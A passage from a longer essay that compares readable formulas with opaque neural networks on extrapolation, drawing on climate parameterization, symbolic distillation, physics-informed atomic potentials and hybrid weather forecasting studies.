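A formula's readability doesn't affect its predictions. If someone turned Newton's law of gravity into unreadable machine code, the program would predict the same orbits. Legibility can improve accuracy outside the training regime only indirectly, either because the search for a readable model rules out flexible ones that extrapolate badly or because a reader notices a mistake and corrects it. The comparisons so far scored fixed models that nobody could correct, so they can only show the benefit of restricting the search to simple forms.

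Separating the two properties requires comparing legible and opaque models, each with and without built-in physics, on the same problem. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) tested all four combinations in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, although their main aim was to make neural networks more reliable in a warmer climate.

### Four models of the same air

The models had to predict how storms, radiation and turbulence heat and moisten a column of air about 100 km wide. In a climate simulator, a parameterization does this job. The models received the temperature and humidity at 30 heights, along with a few surface conditions. The data came from detailed simulations of a planet covered by ocean. The models learned from a planet 4 K colder than a reference climate similar to today's and were tested on one 4 K warmer than the reference.

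The legible model was a linear regression, which predicts each output as a weighted sum of the inputs. The opaque one was a neural network. The researchers built two versions of each, one with ordinary inputs and one with inputs rescaled using known physics so that their range would change little as the climate warmed.

| | Ordinary inputs | Inputs rescaled with physics |
|---|---|---|
| Legible: linear regression | 288 → 759 | 295 → 671 |
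| Opaque: neural network | 172 → 2,167 | 169 → 422 |

*Mean squared errors from Beucler and colleagues, in W²/m⁴, first in the cold training climate and then in the climate 8 K warmer.*

With ordinary inputs, the ranking reverses as the claim predicts. The network's error is 40% smaller than the linear model's in the cold climate and almost three times as large in the warm one. With rescaled inputs, the network does better in both climates, and the accuracy lost by choosing the legible model grows from 126 to 249.

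The most important change was to humidity. Specific humidity q is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of moist air. The most vapour that air can normally hold, q_sat, rises by about 7% per kelvin, which makes 31% for 4 K (1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31) and 72% for 8 K. Suppose the air in some place can hold 10 grams per kilogram and actually holds 8. If it warms by 4 K and stays equally close to saturation, it can hold about 13.1 grams and holds about 10.5. That is more than even saturated air held there before, so a network trained only on that place would be extrapolating. But the relative humidity,

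RH = q/q_sat,

is still 80%. In the simulations, the distribution of relative humidity changed little as the planet warmed.

In the tropics of the warm planet, switching to relative humidity cut the network's error by a factor of 5 to 10. Beucler and colleagues also replaced temperature with a measure of how strongly air from near the surface would rise through its surroundings, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface. With all three changes, the network's error was within about 25% of the error of a network trained in the warm climate.

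The rescaled inputs were less reliable when something other than temperature changed:

| Training → test | Linear, ordinary | Linear, rescaled | Network, ordinary | Network, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean planet, warm → cold | 328 | 315 | 386 | 199 |
| Planet with continents, cold → warm | 508 | 459 | 709 | 292 |
| Cold planet, ocean only → continents | 242 | 245 | 1,098 | 297 |
| Warm planet, ocean only → continents | 507 | 529 | 1,354 | 1,241 |
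| Cold planet, continents → ocean only | 299 | 307 | 247 | 312 |

*Mean squared errors on the test climate, from Beucler and colleagues, in W²/m⁴.*

When the temperature changed, the network with rescaled inputs always had the smallest error. When models trained on an ocean planet were tested on one with continents, ordinary linear regression beat both networks, although the networks had been more accurate in the training climate. So built-in physics did not remove this reversal. One likely reason is that the rescaling of evaporation works less well over land. Standard techniques against overfitting cut the error of the network with rescaled inputs from 297 to 224 on the cold planet, slightly below linear regression's 242, and from 1,241 to 567 on the warm planet, still above linear regression's 507.

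Beucler and colleagues attribute the robustness of ordinary linear regression to its small number of adjustable parameters, not to its readability. That number is only relatively small, since the model has over 7,000 coefficients. A person can read any one of its equations, but the model as a whole is not compact.

These tests scored each prediction separately, but errors can build up in a running simulator. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (2025) replaced the deep-convection scheme in the climate model ARP-GEM with neural networks and ran the model for five years with seas 4 K warmer than today's. With absolute humidity as an input, the rainfall error rose from 0.65 mm per day in the present climate to 0.98 in the warmer one. With relative humidity instead, the error in the warmer climate was 0.85, which avoided about 40% of the increase.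 Outgoing infrared radiation also improved, but the pattern of solar radiation got worse, possibly because the model made too much liquid cloud water. All these errors are differences from ARP-GEM with its usual scheme, not from observations.

### Formulas distilled from networks

The opposite experiment keeps the built-in physics and changes the legibility. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) did this by training a network and then searching for a formula that reproduces what it computes, a method called distillation.

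A graph network computes a "message" for each pair of objects, adds up the messages each object receives, and makes a prediction from the sum. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces as the messages. This structure also makes it easier to find a formula. If the message and the final step each have a billion candidate formulas, there are 10¹⁸ combinations to search when looking for both together. After training, one can search for each separately, which leaves two billion candidates.

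The hardest test concerned halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. From a simulation with 215,854 halos, the network learned to predict the overdensity δ, the amount by which the density around a halo exceeds the average, divided by the average. The distilled formula was

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇),

where M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the seven C's are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

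Cranmer and colleagues then removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1 and repeated the procedure. The search returned a formula of the same form. On the remaining halos, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the removed halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose to 0.089. G(d) therefore changed sign, from +0.018 to −0.053, on a problem with no known exact formula.

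The researchers measured the errors on familiar halos on the training set, which probably makes the network look more accurate than it is. The way they split the data may also have hurt the network, because no remaining halo had δ above 1 and a flexible network could learn that δ levels off there. GraphCast's rain forecasts leveled off in a similar way when Sun and colleagues capped the rain in its training data. A formula with seven constants has much less freedom to flatten near the cutoff. An opaque model with equally few constants might have done as well as the formula, but the experiment didn't include one.

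In *Learning Governing Equations of Unobserved States in Dynamical Systems*, Grigorian, George and Arridge kept even more of the physics fixed. They simulated three species that eat one another, with populations x, y and z. Their model knew the equations for x and z, but it had no data on y and used a neural network for y's rate of change. They trained it on less than half of one population cycle and continued the prediction for about four cycles. The prediction was poor, although two of the three equations were exactly right. PySR then turned the network's output into

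dy/dt = −1.0004y + xy − yz.

The true coefficient of y is −1, and with this formula the model followed the real populations closely to the end.

This comparison changes more than legibility, because the formula is also the correct law. PySR could find it because the law uses only multiplication, addition and subtraction, which the search allowed. The method still worked with 5% noise in the data but generally failed with 10%. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) reports a similar success on the Lorenz system, a simple, chaotic model of convection. The distilled equations predicted the system better than the network they came from, but the true equations are again short.

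A network can also extrapolate well without anyone distilling it into a formula. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trained a graph network on the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads, and found that it worked on data unlike its training examples. Symbolic regression then showed that the network had learned exactly a standard numerical scheme, which divides space into cells and adds up the heat that flows between neighbours. The formula explains why the network extrapolates well, but it could hardly do better, since both compute the same thing.

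Distillation can also lose what the network learned. In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, some of the formulas lost it on unfamiliar inputs. Reproducing only the network's boundary between two phases worked better, and a simple polynomial did this in every unfamiliar test.

Readable formulas with no physics built in can extrapolate well too. In *UniSymNet* (2025), two formula-finding programs beat a neural network and a support vector machine on inputs from twice the training range. But short formulas had generated that data. On the real measurements in Muckley and colleagues' study, readable models did not outperform the black boxes on average.

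### A network that sets the constants of a bond formula

Built-in physics can also take the form of a whole formula with a network inside it. Purja Pun, Batra and colleagues (2018), in *Physically-informed artificial neural networks for atomistic modeling of materials*, write the energy of an atom as

Eᵢ = Φ(Rᵢ, pᵢ),

where Rᵢ stands for the positions of the neighbouring atoms, pᵢ is a set of constants and Φ is a physical formula for chemical bonds. Instead of computing the energy directly, the network looks at an atom's surroundings and computes only the constants for that atom. The formula then accounts for repulsion and attraction, for the angles between bonds, and for the way each bond weakens as an atom forms more of them. For aluminium, the energies were about as accurate as those from quantum-mechanical calculations.

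This should limit the damage when the network extrapolates badly. If a network set the constants of the Lennard-Jones formula and made ε half its true value in an unfamiliar arrangement, two atoms separated by half of σ would still have an energy about 8,000 times the true ε. The straight line that let atoms pass through each other gave 29 times ε.

Mishin describes a later version in which one set of constants, fitted to the whole database, largely determines the energy. Far from the training data, the potential should then behave much like an ordinary physical formula. Mishin warns that such potentials can still give unphysical results for structures too unlike familiar ones. The aluminium potential is about a hundred times slower than a traditional one. The ZBL repulsion that many developers now add to learned potentials applies the same idea with less computation, since the physical formula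 dominates only where atoms nearly touch.

A chemist can read Φ but not the network that chooses its constants, so these potentials are opaque models with built-in physics, like NeuralGCM.

### Weather forecasts that combine both

In weather forecasting, hybrid systems consistently improve on the physics-based simulator alone, according to the November 2026 review by Messori and colleagues. In most of the studies, a learned model corrects a simulator's output. One such correction cut the error in wind gusts during storms in the northeastern United States by 47%. Another, applied to both ECMWF's simulator and its learned model AIFS, ranked first for every variable and lead time in a 2025 competition on forecasts several weeks ahead.

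Other systems run the two kinds of model together. A Chinese team continually nudged the large-scale winds in a simulator towards FuXi's forecast. The result combined FuXi's skill at predicting cyclone tracks with the simulator's skill at predicting cyclone intensity and heavy rain. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional simulator gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at the edges of the region, but only 3 days ahead when an American simulator supplied them.

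This is strong evidence that combining physics and learning improves forecasts, but weak evidence about what carries over to unfamiliar weather. Most of the studies compare the hybrid only with the uncorrected simulator, so they don't measure what physics adds to a learned model. A learned correction can also go wrong in new conditions. If a simulator usually runs 2 K too cool on hot days, a correction that adds 2 K will overshoot in a heatwave that the simulator forecasts correctly. Messori and colleagues note that hybrids can lose skill in atypical conditions, and they list physical constraints among the largely untested ways to improve forecasts of unprecedented events.

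### Where the constraints come from

These results could mean that a compact law has no special advantage over an opaque model with the right constraints. The network with rescaled inputs supports this reading because it was the most accurate model whenever the planet warmed or cooled. The graph network that learned the heat equation also supports it.

The other reading is that people could choose those constraints only because they already had a legible theory. Relative humidity is a good input because of the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a nineteenth-century law that gives the 7% per kelvin figure. The buoyancy measure also came from theory, and the formula inside the aluminium potential from decades of work on chemical bonds. Beucler and colleagues recommend trying each new input on a simple model, such as linear regression, before giving it to a network.

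Choosing the right physics is hard because a constraint can be true without determining how a model should respond to unfamiliar inputs. Beucler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that obeyed conservation laws almost exactly still made large errors in a warmer climate. Conserving energy also made no robust difference in Clark and colleagues' warming experiments, and both good and bad cyclone forecasts broke the wind balance.

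The two readings are partly compatible, because a theory may be needed to design a model without being needed in the model that makes the predictions. They differ on whether a learned model could find suitable constraints by itself. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, come closest to testing this. They trained a network to convert the temperature and humidity at each height into three numbers, and penalized it if two of them had different distributions in the present climate and one 4 K warmer. They then trained a second network to predict the effects of storms and other moist processes from those two numbers, giving it the correct answers only for the present climate.

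| Inputs | R², present climate | R², 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Chosen by theory | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned | 0.75 | 0.53 |

*Averages over five training runs and all outputs, from Liu and O'Gorman.*

The learned inputs did slightly better than relative humidity and buoyancy, without anyone specifying a formula for them. This partly favours the first reading, but theory-based inputs gave more consistent results across training runs, and the two approaches were about equal in a version of the test that included radiation. Liu and O'Gorman also had to give the network examples of a warmer atmosphere, which came from a simulator built on known equations. People who understood why relative humidity works came up with the idea of looking for inputs that stay the same across climates.

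A stricter test would give the network neither theory-based inputs nor any examples from the new conditions. If the network still found constraints as good as the theory-based ones in several fields, the second reading would be hard to defend. If a person or a simulator repeatedly had to supply the constraints, that would support the second reading.

Neither result would show whether simple models extrapolate well because people can read them. One could test this by comparing a distilled formula with unreadable models that have the same structure and equally few constants. If the unreadable models did equally well on cases far from the training data, limited flexibility would be enough to explain the formula's success.

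Measuring how much legibility helps would require an experiment with people. One group of experts could receive a formula, and another a program that makes identical predictions but that they can only query. Both groups would learn what was about to change, such as a lid being put on the coffee cup, and could revise their model before predicting the new cases. If the group with the formula then made smaller errors, the difference would be due to legibility.
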